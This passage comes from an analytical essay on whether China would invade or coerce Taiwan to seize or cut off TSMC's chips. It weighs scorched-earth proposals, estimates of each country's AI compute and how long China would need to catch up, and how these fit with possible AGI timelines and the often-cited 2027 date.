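McKinney and Harris wanted to go further. Their article in Parameters, the journal of the US Army War College, takes its title from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole beneath a broken nest. They think that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened, and that an American threat to fight is therefore dangerous and hard to believe. They propose other ways to make conquest so damaging to China that Beijing would prefer the status quo. The most famous part of their plan is a "targeted scorched-earth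 strategy", in which Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded.

McKinney and Harris's plan was mainly meant to deter an invasion, though people often take it as a way to stop China from using the fabs. They want Beijing to fear losing chips that the Chinese economy depends on, which adds an explicit threat to the Chinese half of the silicon shield. They also want Washington to make the status quo easier for Beijing to accept, which their critics mention less often.

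Some American politicians later voiced similar ideas. Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, argued for destroying the fabs and compared it to Britain's decision in 1940 to sink the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned threatening to blow up TSMC as one idea for deterring China, though he said he wasn't recommending it.

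Chiu Kuo-cheng, then the defence minister, responded that Taiwan's forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities. Chen Ming-tong, who ran the National Security Bureau, had already told legislators in 2022 that even if China got hold of the golden hen, it wouldn't lay golden eggs. Yadav and Reason take this to mean that Taiwan would rather sabotage the machines than demolish the plants. A simpler reading is that Chen, like Liu, thought Taiwan didn't need to do either, because TSMC can't work without its foreign suppliers.

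The Council on Foreign Relations agrees with Chen and gives three reasons for dropping the threat. First, Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming island, so wrecking the chip industry would not deter an invasion. Second, the talk helps Chinese propaganda. In February 2023 Chinese state media began accusing the Biden administration of a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister repeated the phrase a month later. Taiwanese people who expect the United States to bomb their best-known company may be less willing to fight. Third, the United States could get the same result by forbidding American firms to supply the plants. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also prefers an embargo, and adds that Taiwan's own forces would need chips for their missiles during the war.

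The third reason is the weakest, because an embargo lasts only as long as governments enforce it. Yadav and Reason doubt that countries would keep up sanctions against an economy as large as China's. If they are right, demolishing the plants, which can't be undone, would keep China from using them even after an embargo ended.

But if China attacks to cut off America's chip supply, Taiwan would achieve that goal for it by destroying the plants. This is a worse problem than any on this list. Threatening to destroy the plants could deter a Chinese leader who wants to own TSMC, or one whose economy badly needs its chips, but it would give a leader who mainly fears American AI another reason to invade.

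Sabotage would do less permanent harm. Yadav and Reason suggest damaging the masks or contaminating the mirrors in the EUV machines, which would leave the buildings and most of the equipment intact. If Taiwan did this early and then won, it would have crippled its own industry needlessly, but if it waited until defeat was certain, Chinese soldiers might already be in the plants. A few engineers who hated the occupiers could also do the damage without the government's approval, and it would be hard for China to prevent this without keeping away the people it needed.

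### What China could still get from a damaged industry

Even if the plants never ran at full strength again, China would gain EUV machines to study. It has tried for years to build its own, and TSMC has more working ones than anyone else. Chinese engineers could take some apart and run tests on the others. This would probably save China years of work, but it would not produce chips soon. The machines depend on mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can make to the required precision, and measuring those mirrors would not show engineers how to polish new ones.

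The engineers might be worth more than the machines. *Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024) gives the example of Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 people from the German rocket programme and related fields to America after 1945. The US Army estimated that their experience advanced American rocketry by ten years. Most of those Germans, though, were glad to leave a ruined country for well-paid work with the winners. China could offer Taiwanese engineers high salaries, as Chinese chipmakers have done successfully for years, and many of those with families on the island might see no alternative. But Collins and Erickson point out that it is easier to frighten people out of doing something than to make them do it well. TSMC's advantage comes from thousands of people who notice small faults and fix them in the middle of the night, and a slight drop in effort could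 ruin its output.

In 1945 American troops took more than 80 managers and scientists west from the Zeiss works at Jena before handing the town over to the Soviets. The Soviets later removed most of the machinery and several hundred specialists. The people who had gone west started again at Oberkochen with very little equipment, and their company now makes the mirrors for ASML. The Jena works also recovered and served the Eastern bloc for decades, so they were still valuable to the Soviets. One can't separate the effect of the people from that of the two economies they worked in, but the case suggests that losing a few dozen of the right engineers can matter more than losing a factory.

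Yadav and Reason consider evacuating such people from Taiwan, perhaps to Japan or South Korea. Nobody could evacuate all of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees, but a small group with rare knowledge might fit on a few aircraft. Someone would have to choose them beforehand, and Taiwan would have to hold out long enough for them to leave. Even then, China might be able to replace some of them with engineers from its own companies.

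The older production lines have the best chance of working again. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, which it used to make Nvidia's A100, doesn't use EUV light. SMIC makes its own 7-nanometre chips with the same older type of lithography, so China has some stocks of the parts and people who understand the process. Much older lines would be of little use for AI. Collins and Erickson estimate that chips made on a 28-nanometre process would need about seven times as much electricity as Nvidia's H100 for the same work.

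### Taking over TSMC without an invasion

All these problems would be much smaller if nobody attacked the plants. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson imagine how China might get control of TSMC by threats alone. They call this unlikely but dangerous enough to plan for.

The scenario begins in May 2027 with live-fire exercises around Taiwan. China orders ships and aircraft bound for the island to stop on the mainland for inspection. Insurers warn shipping companies to stay away, food and fuel run low, and the United States decides not to send its navy through the exercise zones. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their deliveries are safe. By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. SMIC and China's state chip fund then offer to buy 51% of the company, and the exercises will end if TSMC and Taipei agree.

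This would appeal to Beijing because the fabs would keep running, with the power on, the engineers at work and ASML's technicians already in the building. The United States would also have to decide whether to fire the first shot over a quarantine and a share purchase. Collins and Erickson think that American allies, and powerful companies in America itself, might then refuse to cut off a TSMC that belonged to China, because doing so would badly damage their own economies. In the 2024 paper they estimate that replacing Taiwan's lost capacity elsewhere would take at least two to three years, and more realistically five. These estimates are for building new plants in other countries, not for how fast China could restart captured ones, but customers facing a wait that long might give in.

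The share purchase is the weakest part of the story. TSMC's chairman can't sell a majority of the company because he doesn't own one. Collins and Erickson report that American investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taipei and 68% of those traded in New York, and that the largest single shareholder was a Taiwanese government fund. An American court or regulator could freeze a sale that the Chinese navy had forced. Taiwan could also give its government a "golden share" with the right to veto any takeover, as Britain has done with Rolls-Royce. The purchase would also be more expensive now, as TSMC has been worth more than $1 trillion since 2025.

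But Beijing wouldn't need to own the shares if it controlled the government in Taipei. A frightened Taiwanese government could agree to a political settlement that gave Beijing a say over TSMC's exports, and no foreign court could reverse that. This seems more plausible than a purchase, although Taiwan's leaders would have to surrender before anyone had defeated them. Some angry staff would still leave and others would work slowly, but far more would probably stay than after an invasion that had killed their neighbours.

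China would also take a risk if it used a TSMC gained this way to deny America compute. If ASML, the Japanese chemical firms and the memory makers went on supplying TSMC, it would be because their own countries needed its chips. In the 2024 paper, Collins and Erickson suggest that Beijing might reserve the most powerful chips for Chinese firms. The more it kept, the less reason other governments would have to let the supplies through. Beijing could still gain a great deal of money and influence from TSMC, and enough chips to end China's shortage.

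### How much AI compute capture would bring

China's quickest gain would be the chips already on the island. Epoch AI estimates that chips take eight weeks to go from packaging to shipping, so at any time about 15% of a year's AI chips have their memory attached but haven't reached a customer. China could seize any of these still in Taiwan and use them almost immediately. Another eight weeks' worth of processors would be waiting for packaging and memory. Both amounts are upper limits, because American companies would surely fly out as many chips as they could once a crisis began.

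After an invasion and a firm embargo, China should expect no steady supply of the newest chips for at least several years. It would first have to repair the damage from the fighting, any sabotage and the sudden loss of electricity, and then find substitutes for the parts and service that ASML provides. Finding them could take as long as building a Chinese EUV machine. If it did, TSMC's most advanced plants would give China little that it couldn't have had without a war.

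The 7-nanometre lines might restart within a year or two if they came through the fighting mostly intact. About 60 processors the size of an A100 fit on one wafer, so if China processed 10,000 wafers a month and half the processors worked, the lines would produce 3.6 million working processors a year. An A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so this would equal about 1.1 million H100s a year. That would help a country short of chips considerably, but American companies would have had several more years of production from newer plants elsewhere. China would also need memory for all these processors.

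A takeover by threats is the only case in which China would gain a lot of compute quickly. If Beijing reserved half of TSMC's AI chips for Chinese companies, they would get about as many new chips each year as all other buyers together. Beijing could first divert Nvidia's chips to them, within weeks. Chinese designs would take longer, probably a year or more, because engineers have to adapt a chip to TSMC's process before the plants can make it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would also have to decide whether to keep supplying memory to a company that took orders from Beijing.

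## Would cutting off Taiwan's chips change who leads in AI?

If China only wanted to stop American companies from getting new chips, it could wreck TSMC's plants with missiles, or blockade Taiwan and leave the plants intact. A blockade would have to stop aircraft as well as ships, because chips are light and expensive and usually leave the island by air. A blockade's advantage over missiles is that Beijing could lift it in exchange for concessions.

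The effect of a cutoff on the AI race would depend on how many chips each country already had and how many it could make without Taiwan.

### The case that it would help China

Aidan Powers-Riggs and Sam Bresnick, two Washington researchers, give the fullest version of the argument in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025). In their account, China has plenty of data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but too few advanced chips. They report that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, had to delay a model because it lacked computing power. America's lead therefore rests largely on chips that Taiwan makes and that Washington won't let China buy. If Chinese leaders came to think that this lead was about to become insurmountable, they could slow America down by cutting off the chips.

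As TSMC's plants in Arizona grow, an attack on the ones in Taiwan would do America less harm, so if Beijing were considering an attack, it would have a reason to act early. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought America was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan for chips before 2030. They write that politics, not AI, will matter most to Beijing, and that a fragile economy and doubts about the PLA's readiness are reasons for it to wait.

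Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see China's 2025 export controls on rare earth metals and magnets as a sign that Beijing is increasingly willing to attack American supply chains. But those controls also weaken the case for war, because they gave Beijing a way to hurt American industry without using force. They expect this leverage to fade over time, but while it lasts, using it would harm China much less than a blockade would.

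*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is more alarming. It argues that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's AI much more than China's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to withstand the shock better because it spends as much on its chip industry each year as the whole CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises new fabs. They think the invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and let China become a "unipolar force".

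An invasion of Taiwan could easily cut America's supply of new chips by more than China's and still leave America ahead, if America already had enough chips. The amount China spends on fabs doesn't show who would lead either, because expensive fabs can still produce very little.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power threatens to sabotage its rivals' AI projects to deter them from seeking dominance through AI. This could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would be a clumsy way to do the same thing. It would affect every American AI project at once, but only after the chips already in production ran out in two to four months, and it would probably start a war. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that sabotage is fairly easy, a Chinese leader who feared one American project would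 have better ways to stop it.

### How many chips each country has

Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100 chip. The measure ignores memory and software, so it probably makes Chinese chips look better than they are. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of them, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Adding smaller American owners such as xAI, and allowing for data centres abroad, gives the United States roughly 15 million.

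Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at just over 5%, but leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives about 11%, measured by the electricity the chips use, and assumes that this will rise to 15% by 2031. China's share is higher on that measure because its chips need more power for the same work.

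The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst got nearly the same answer by separately estimating how much compute Chinese models need. The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of a war on each source.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk) | What a war would change |
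|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | They keep running, and China keeps making more |
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | They keep running, but China can't buy more |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | They keep running, but few new ones arrive |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | China loses nearly all of them at once |

At the start of a war, China would lose access to the chips it rents abroad, which make up more than a third of its compute. Most of them are in Southeast Asia, and their owners depend on American suppliers and would have to obey American sanctions. That would leave about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, close to the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

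The smuggling figure is the least reliable of the estimates for chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its analysts counted almost 300,000 in cases uncovered by prosecutors and journalists, then guessed what fraction of smuggling gets detected. They checked the result against reports of how many sellers in China offer banned chips and how many each one sells. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites a gap in customs records that may also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Even the highest estimate would leave China with less than a fifth of what America has.

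By ChinaTalk's figures, half of the compute inside China comes from foreign chips, nearly all made by TSMC. Some of the chips counted as Chinese also contain TSMC-made processors, because the company unknowingly supplied Huawei through another Chinese customer until 2024. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, concludes from this dependence that America might keep much of its lead after a cut-off. China would lose its foreign supply too, because Nvidia would stop selling there and Washington would crack down on smuggling.

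This argument was stronger in 2025, when smugglers alone brought an estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents into China. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. China now has less foreign supply to lose, apart from whatever smugglers still bring in, and depends more on what it can make itself.

### What China can make without Taiwan

Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei rates each chip at about half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so together they would equal about 375,000 H100s. Huawei's other chips and those of its Chinese competitors might bring the total China adds that year to about half a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the world added about 13 million in 2025, tripling the global stock.

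SMIC makes the 950PR on a 7-nanometre-class process without EUV machines. Its older machines must print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error, and SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. It wants to expand its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and then to half a million by 2030. The second target looks very ambitious for a company that can't buy the best tools, and the MATCH Act would block its access to more of those it can still buy.

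Memory may hold China back even more than SMIC does, because more processors from SMIC won't help if there is no memory to put beside them. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own memory, but hasn't revealed who makes it. Prices also suggest a shortage. In September, Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its next chip, the 950DT, 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Elonce's *Fabricantes chinos aumentaron hasta 50% el precio de los chips* adds that American controls have pushed Chinese companies towards unofficial suppliers, who can charge several times the normal price.

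A war would make all this harder. The forum post predicts that chip production would suffer much less in China than in Taiwan, because Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the plants. That is probably right for the first few months. But SMIC relies on many of the same foreign suppliers as TSMC, so an embargo would gradually damage it too. SMIC would cope better than TSMC, because it has spent years preparing for an embargo and has no EUV machines to maintain. The United States might also bomb SMIC's plants, particularly if China had bombed TSMC's. If both companies lost their plants, the country with more chips already installed would stay ahead.

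### What America could make without Taiwan

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is making 4-nanometre chips and earning a profit. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to begin moving machines into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. The second fab should make 3-nanometre chips in volume from the second half of 2027, according to ABC15's *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline*. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned spending in Arizona to $265 billion, which could eventually pay for ten fabs and two packaging plants. But TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* notes that the company gave no timetable for building them.

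AI processors don't take many wafers, so even one fab, though small beside TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, could make a lot of them. When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 of Nvidia's largest processors, so if half of them worked, the fab could make 7.2 million working processors a year. Nvidia's B200 chip joins two such processors and equals about 2.5 H100s, so that would be roughly 9 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of what the world added in 2025.

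The fab doesn't do this now because it also makes processors for phones and PCs. In a war, the president could use the Defense Production Act to put AI chips first. This rough calculation suggests that America could get many more processors without Taiwan than people usually assume.

Without Taiwan, the United States would struggle to turn processors made in Arizona into finished chips. When Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote, those processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and most of the world's advanced packaging is still there. Joseph Chen (2026) reports in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand this work in Arizona. Amkor said in 2025 that its new plant there would start production in early 2028. Until then, a war could leave Arizona making more processors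 than the available plants could package. Amkor's plants in South Korea and Intel's in New Mexico could handle some of them, though Nvidia would have to adapt its chips to Intel's methods.

America would also need memory chips from South Korea, which has reason to fear a war nearby, and Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan. But America is better placed than China because its allies already make these chips in large quantities, and the main problem would be shipping them safely.

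Estimates of how long the world would take to replace TSMC vary widely. The forum post cites one estimate that other companies would catch up in 20 months, and another that world processor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The second is much too pessimistic for AI chips because of TSMC's plants in Arizona, but even a 20-month recovery would leave American companies well short of the growth they are planning for.

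### How long would China need to catch up?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that America has 100 units of compute and China has 15, and that after a cut-off America can add only 5 a year. If China adds 10 a year, it gains 5 a year on America and catches up in 85/5 = 17 years. If it adds 40 a year, it catches up in 85/35, or about 2.4 years. A cut-off almost immediately stops the gap from growing, but the gap closes quickly only if China already makes a lot of chips.

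In general, if G is the gap, c is what China adds each year and a is what America adds, China draws level after

t = G / (c − a)

years. If c is smaller than a, it never does.

At the end of 2025, America had 15 million H100-equivalents and there were about 1.8 million inside China, so the actual gap was about 13 million. The next table shows how long China would need to close it at different rates of production. The first Chinese rate is roughly that of 2026. The second assumes that SMIC achieves its fivefold expansion and production of all the other parts keeps pace. The third assumes the same for SMIC's 2030 target.

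| America adds each year | China adds each year | Years to parity if no chips wear out | Years to parity if 10% wear out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 million | 26 | 13 |
| Nothing | 2.5 million | 5 | 4 |
| 1 million | 2.5 million | 9 | 6 |
| 3 million | 2.5 million | Never | Never |
| Nothing | 12.5 million | 1 | 1 |

At its 2026 rate of production, China would need decades to catch up even if America never got another chip. The 3 million a year in the fourth row is only a third of what the first Arizona fab could supply if someone packaged its processors. The reversal that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would therefore require China to make several times more chips than it does now while America fails to solve its packaging problem.

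These times are also probably too short for a war starting today, because American companies installed more chips throughout 2026. If the world installed only as many chips in 2026 as in 2025 and America got three-quarters of them, the gap would now be over 20 million, and every finite time in the third column would be more than 50% longer.

Wear makes a difference because the country with more chips loses more of them. If a fraction d of all chips fails each year, the time becomes

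t = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG / (c − a)).

If d is 10%, the 17 years in the invented example fall to about 10, but the 2.4 years fall only to 2.2. Wear matters most when China catches up slowly, because more American chips break in the meantime. In the first row of the table, the two countries would have equal compute after 13 years, at about 4 million H100-equivalents each. By then China would have little more than doubled its compute, while America would have lost nearly three-quarters of its own.

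Nobody knows the right value of d. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year. Many of those chips probably worked again after a reset or a repair, so the rate of permanent loss should be lower. Owners normally retire old chips because new ones do the same work with less electricity, but if they couldn't buy new ones, they would keep the old ones running as long as possible.

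Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that Arizona's growth gives Beijing a reason to attack early, but China also has a reason to wait until its own chip production grows. A cut-off in 2026 would leave China far behind for many years, while one after a large expansion at SMIC could quickly put it ahead. The best moment for China would be when it could already make millions of chips a year and America still couldn't package its own. That moment may never come, because Amkor's plant is due in 2028 and no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume.

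### Could China gain without taking the lead?

A Chinese leader who feared American superintelligence might be satisfied with delaying it by ten years, even if America still got there first. If so, the denial version is stronger than the table suggests, because a cut-off would sharply slow America's growth.

Suppose that superintelligence requires 60 million H100-equivalents, four times what America had at the end of 2025. If America's stock kept tripling every year, as the world's did in 2025, it would reach 60 million in about 15 months. If America could add only 3 million a year after a cut-off, it would need 15 years. The 60 million is invented, and nobody knows the real figure, but any number well above America's current stock gives a similar result.

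A lower figure would make the cut-off nearly useless. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were only about a ninth of the American total, and it used about half of them to serve its customers. Companies used much of the remaining American compute for other things, such as choosing which advertisements to show. In an emergency, Washington could order the owners to lend their chips to a single project, which might then have several times as much compute as any laboratory has today. Connecting chips in scattered data centres would waste some of their computing power, and losing ordinary services would be expensive. But a government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence during a war with China would probably accept those losses.

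Better algorithms would also keep reducing the number of chips the project needed. Attacking TSMC could backfire by convincing American leaders that AI was important enough to justify such a project. Without the attack, they might have left the chips to companies that were using most of them for other purposes.

So cutting off Taiwan's chips would work best if the US still needed many times more chips than it had, and would do little if the US already had enough. Chinese leaders would have no reliable way to tell which was the case.

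### Do export controls leave China with less to lose?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, like Ben Thompson, argue that American export controls have weakened the silicon shield. When the United States and China both bought AI chips from Taiwan, a war would have held back AI development in both countries. Now that the controls restrict China's purchases, a war would mainly hold back the United States.

This is convincing for AI chips alone, but Beijing is responsible too. Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, in July 2025. Beijing then limited imports of it, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling. In 2026 Washington offered to license the stronger H200, but Nvidia's share in China still fell to zero. Beijing seems to want Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. This is a problem for Thompson's proposal to sell China more chips, because China may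 refuse to depend on them.

Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable and poorly documented. Beijing's policy therefore has a drawback, and it might change if Huawei keeps falling short. For now, selling H200s to China would probably restore only a little of the shield.

The usual reply is that China would still lose far more than AI chips. It buys huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan for the phones, computers and cars it makes, many of them for export. Defense Priorities cites a finding that Chinese companies made only 5.9% of the chips used in China in 2020. That share has since risen, but China is still one of the world's two largest chip markets, and losing Taiwan's chips would hurt Chinese factories as well as American ones.

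The rest of China's trade is worth far more. Defense Priorities also cites a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the American military. RAND estimated that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10%. China's economy is now worth nearly $20 trillion, so a 25% loss would be almost $5 trillion. China bought about $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the American restrictions of April 2025. The dollar value of the chips that the controls have cut off is well under 1% of what China would lose in such a war.

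If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, the price of AI chips hugely understates their importance. But the export controls weaken Taiwan's shield a lot only if China's leader already believes this. For any other leader, the controls have hardly changed how much China would lose in a war.

Defense Priorities doubts that the shield was ever strong. It argues that if Beijing cares enough about losing Taiwan's chips to be deterred, it will wait until it can make its own and then attack. If Beijing is willing to accept a war with the United States, losing some chips won't stop it. The first argument is weaker than the second, because China has been trying to become self-sufficient in chips for over a decade, and the shield would have worked if it postponed a war for that long.

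### Should the United States fight for the chips?

Several American writers have argued that the United States should defend Taiwan because of its chips. Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND, argued in The Atlantic in 2022 that safeguarding the island was the solution to America's microchip problem. Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote the same year that Washington had to deter Beijing from seizing the chips. Both articles came out before ChatGPT. The argument is stronger now because America needs many more advanced chips and more of its economy depends on them.

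Defense Priorities argues that a war would cost much more than the chips are worth. It cites a 2021 industry study, which estimated that losing Taiwan's foundries for a year would cost electronic device makers $490 billion in revenue, and that permanently replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. RAND's estimate of America's losses in a severe war comes to $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year for an economy of about $30 trillion, not counting deaths or the risk of nuclear attack. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona alone equals three-quarters of the $350 billion, although fabs have become more expensive since 2021.

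A war to protect the supply of Taiwan's chips would itself cut off that supply, because no fab can work under bombardment or without power. American forces might save the island and still get no chips from it for a year or more. Keeping the plants out of China's hands is a slightly better reason to fight, but it would hardly justify a war, because China would get so little from captured fabs.

The chips are a better reason to deter a war than to fight one. A believable threat to defend Taiwan protects the chip supply without loss of life, as long as Beijing never tests it. Defense Priorities sees a contradiction in this, because a threat to fight is credible only if America would prefer fighting to giving in, and it is hard to see why it would for chips that the fighting would destroy. Supporters of deterrence can reply that America has other reasons to carry out the threat, above all its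 alliances with Japan and South Korea, and that the chips are only an additional one.

Defense Priorities also warns that sending more forces to the region could provoke an attack, because the forces would take years to arrive and Beijing might prefer to act before they did. The think tank recommends that the United States avoid provoking China, maintain strategic ambiguity and build fabs at home and in allied countries in the meantime.

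Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument complicates this advice, because new fabs, like new forces, take years to build and give Beijing a reason to act before they are finished. The danger is probably smaller with fabs. More American ships near Taiwan would make it harder for China to take the island, which it wants for many reasons, whereas more fabs in Arizona would only make an attack less useful for slowing American AI. But the fabs would also weaken the American half of the silicon shield, which gives Taiwan more cause to worry.

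## Do the dates fit together?

Beijing has a reason to attack early because TSMC's Arizona plants are growing, and a reason to wait because China's own chip industry is growing too. How much either reason matters depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrived soon after an attack, the captured plants wouldn't have made any chips for China yet. If it took decades, China could have built enough plants of its own without a war.

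### When captured fabs would help

Let T be the number of years from now until AGI, R the years China would need to get useful compute out of captured fabs, and S the years until it could make enough chips at home without a war. If China attacked today, capturing the fabs could help it reach AGI first only if

R < T < S.

Suppose the captured plants were repaired by year 3 (R) and China had enough chips of its own by year 8 (S). Capture could then help only if AGI came between those years. If AGI came in year 2, the race would be over while engineers were still repairing the plants, and if it came in year 10, China would already have had enough chips of its own for two years.

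Waiting shortens this span. If China attacked w years from now, AGI would have to come after year w + R but before year S. An attack two years from now would help only if AGI came between years 5 and 8, and after five years, attacking for the fabs would be pointless. Because China would have to attack at least R years before AGI arrived, a leader who became convinced of AGI only two years beforehand would be too late. The capture version therefore requires Chinese leaders to believe in AGI well before it is obvious.

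No leader knows T, so the case for seizing the fabs depends on how likely T is to fall inside the span. A leader who thought there was a 30% chance of AGI within three years, 30% in the five years after that and 40% later would expect captured fabs to arrive at a useful time in only 30% of cases, even assuming China could get them running.

The war would also change T, because it would slow the American laboratories. If AGI was two years away and the war delayed it to year 4, fabs that restarted in year 3 could still be useful. But most of China's gain would then come from cutting off America's chips, which it could do without capturing the fabs.

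### How the span moves

The next table shows how the span changes with the assumptions. The eight years for S are only an example.

| Assumption | R | S | When AGI would have to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 years | 8 years | Years 3 to 8 |
| TSMC's older 7-nanometre lines restart quickly and are good enough | 1.5 years | 8 years | Years 1.5 to 8 |
| SMIC meets its 2030 target and China solves its memory shortage | 3 years | 4 years | Years 3 to 4 |
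| The newest lines can't run until China builds its own EUV machines | 8 years or more | 8 years | Never |
| China gains control of TSMC by threats, with the plants running | Less than 1 year | 8 years | Almost any time before year 8 |

Some evidence supports R, mainly the plants' heavy dependence on foreign suppliers. S is much harder to estimate, because "enough" depends on how many chips the United States has. At its 2026 rate of production, China would need decades to match the American stock, but it might need far fewer chips if it could steal a finished model.

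R and S are also connected, because both depend on when China can make its own EUV machines and parts. The span therefore nearly disappears for the most advanced lines. It stays wide only if older chips are good enough or China gets the plants without a battle.

### When a cut-off would help

For the denial version, we can replace R with D, the time until missing deliveries slow the leading laboratories. Chips already in production would keep arriving for two to four months. The laboratories could then keep their research growing for a while by shifting chips from serving customers to research.

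Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses half for research and half for customers, roughly as OpenAI does. If its stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, it would have 150 units for research after a year. If a war cut off its supply but four months of deliveries still arrived, its stock would grow to about 144 units. By using all of them for research, it would have almost as much research compute as it had planned for the end of the year. With only two months of deliveries, it would have 120 units, enough to keep up with its plan for almost ten months. D could therefore be close to a year, although the laboratory would lose nearly all its revenue. If AGI was less than a year away, the laboratories might reach it with existing data centres before the cut-off slowed them.

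If AGI was further away, better algorithms would still bring it closer. If exactly half of AI progress came from them, the least that Aschenbrenner assumes, and the supply of new chips stopped completely, everything after D would take twice as long, so the cut-off would delay AGI by

T − D

years. With a D of one year, this comes to six months if AGI was 18 months away and four years if it was five years away. The real delay could be longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, or shorter, because America would make some chips in Arizona.

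The timing is a problem for the denial version. A cut-off would delay AGI most when AGI was still far away, but that is when Chinese leaders would have the least reason to fear it. By the time they feared AGI enough to start a war, the war might delay it by only a few months.

S limits the denial version less strictly. If China could make enough chips at home, it could keep up without a war, but it might still attack if it feared American AI no matter how good its own AI was.

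### Where 2027 came from

The PLA turns 100 in 2027. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, set goals for the centenary at a meeting in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. The Communist Party announced the goals in October 2020 with very little detail. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says people have confused them with a deadline for unification ever since.

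The 2027 date became famous because of Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the region. In March 2021 he told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan could become real "in the next six years". The Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* points out that he never mentioned 2027. People got the date by adding six to 2021. Takshashila Institution's *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (2026) notes that he was asking Congress for a large budget increase at the time.

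General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, later told Congress that Davidson's warning was based on a speech in which Xi told the PLA to be able to seize Taiwan by 2027 instead of 2035. Neither government has published the speech. In February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, confirmed that Xi wanted the PLA ready by 2027. Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024) quotes him adding, in a caveat many people forgot, that this didn't mean Xi had decided to invade "in 2027 or any other year as well".

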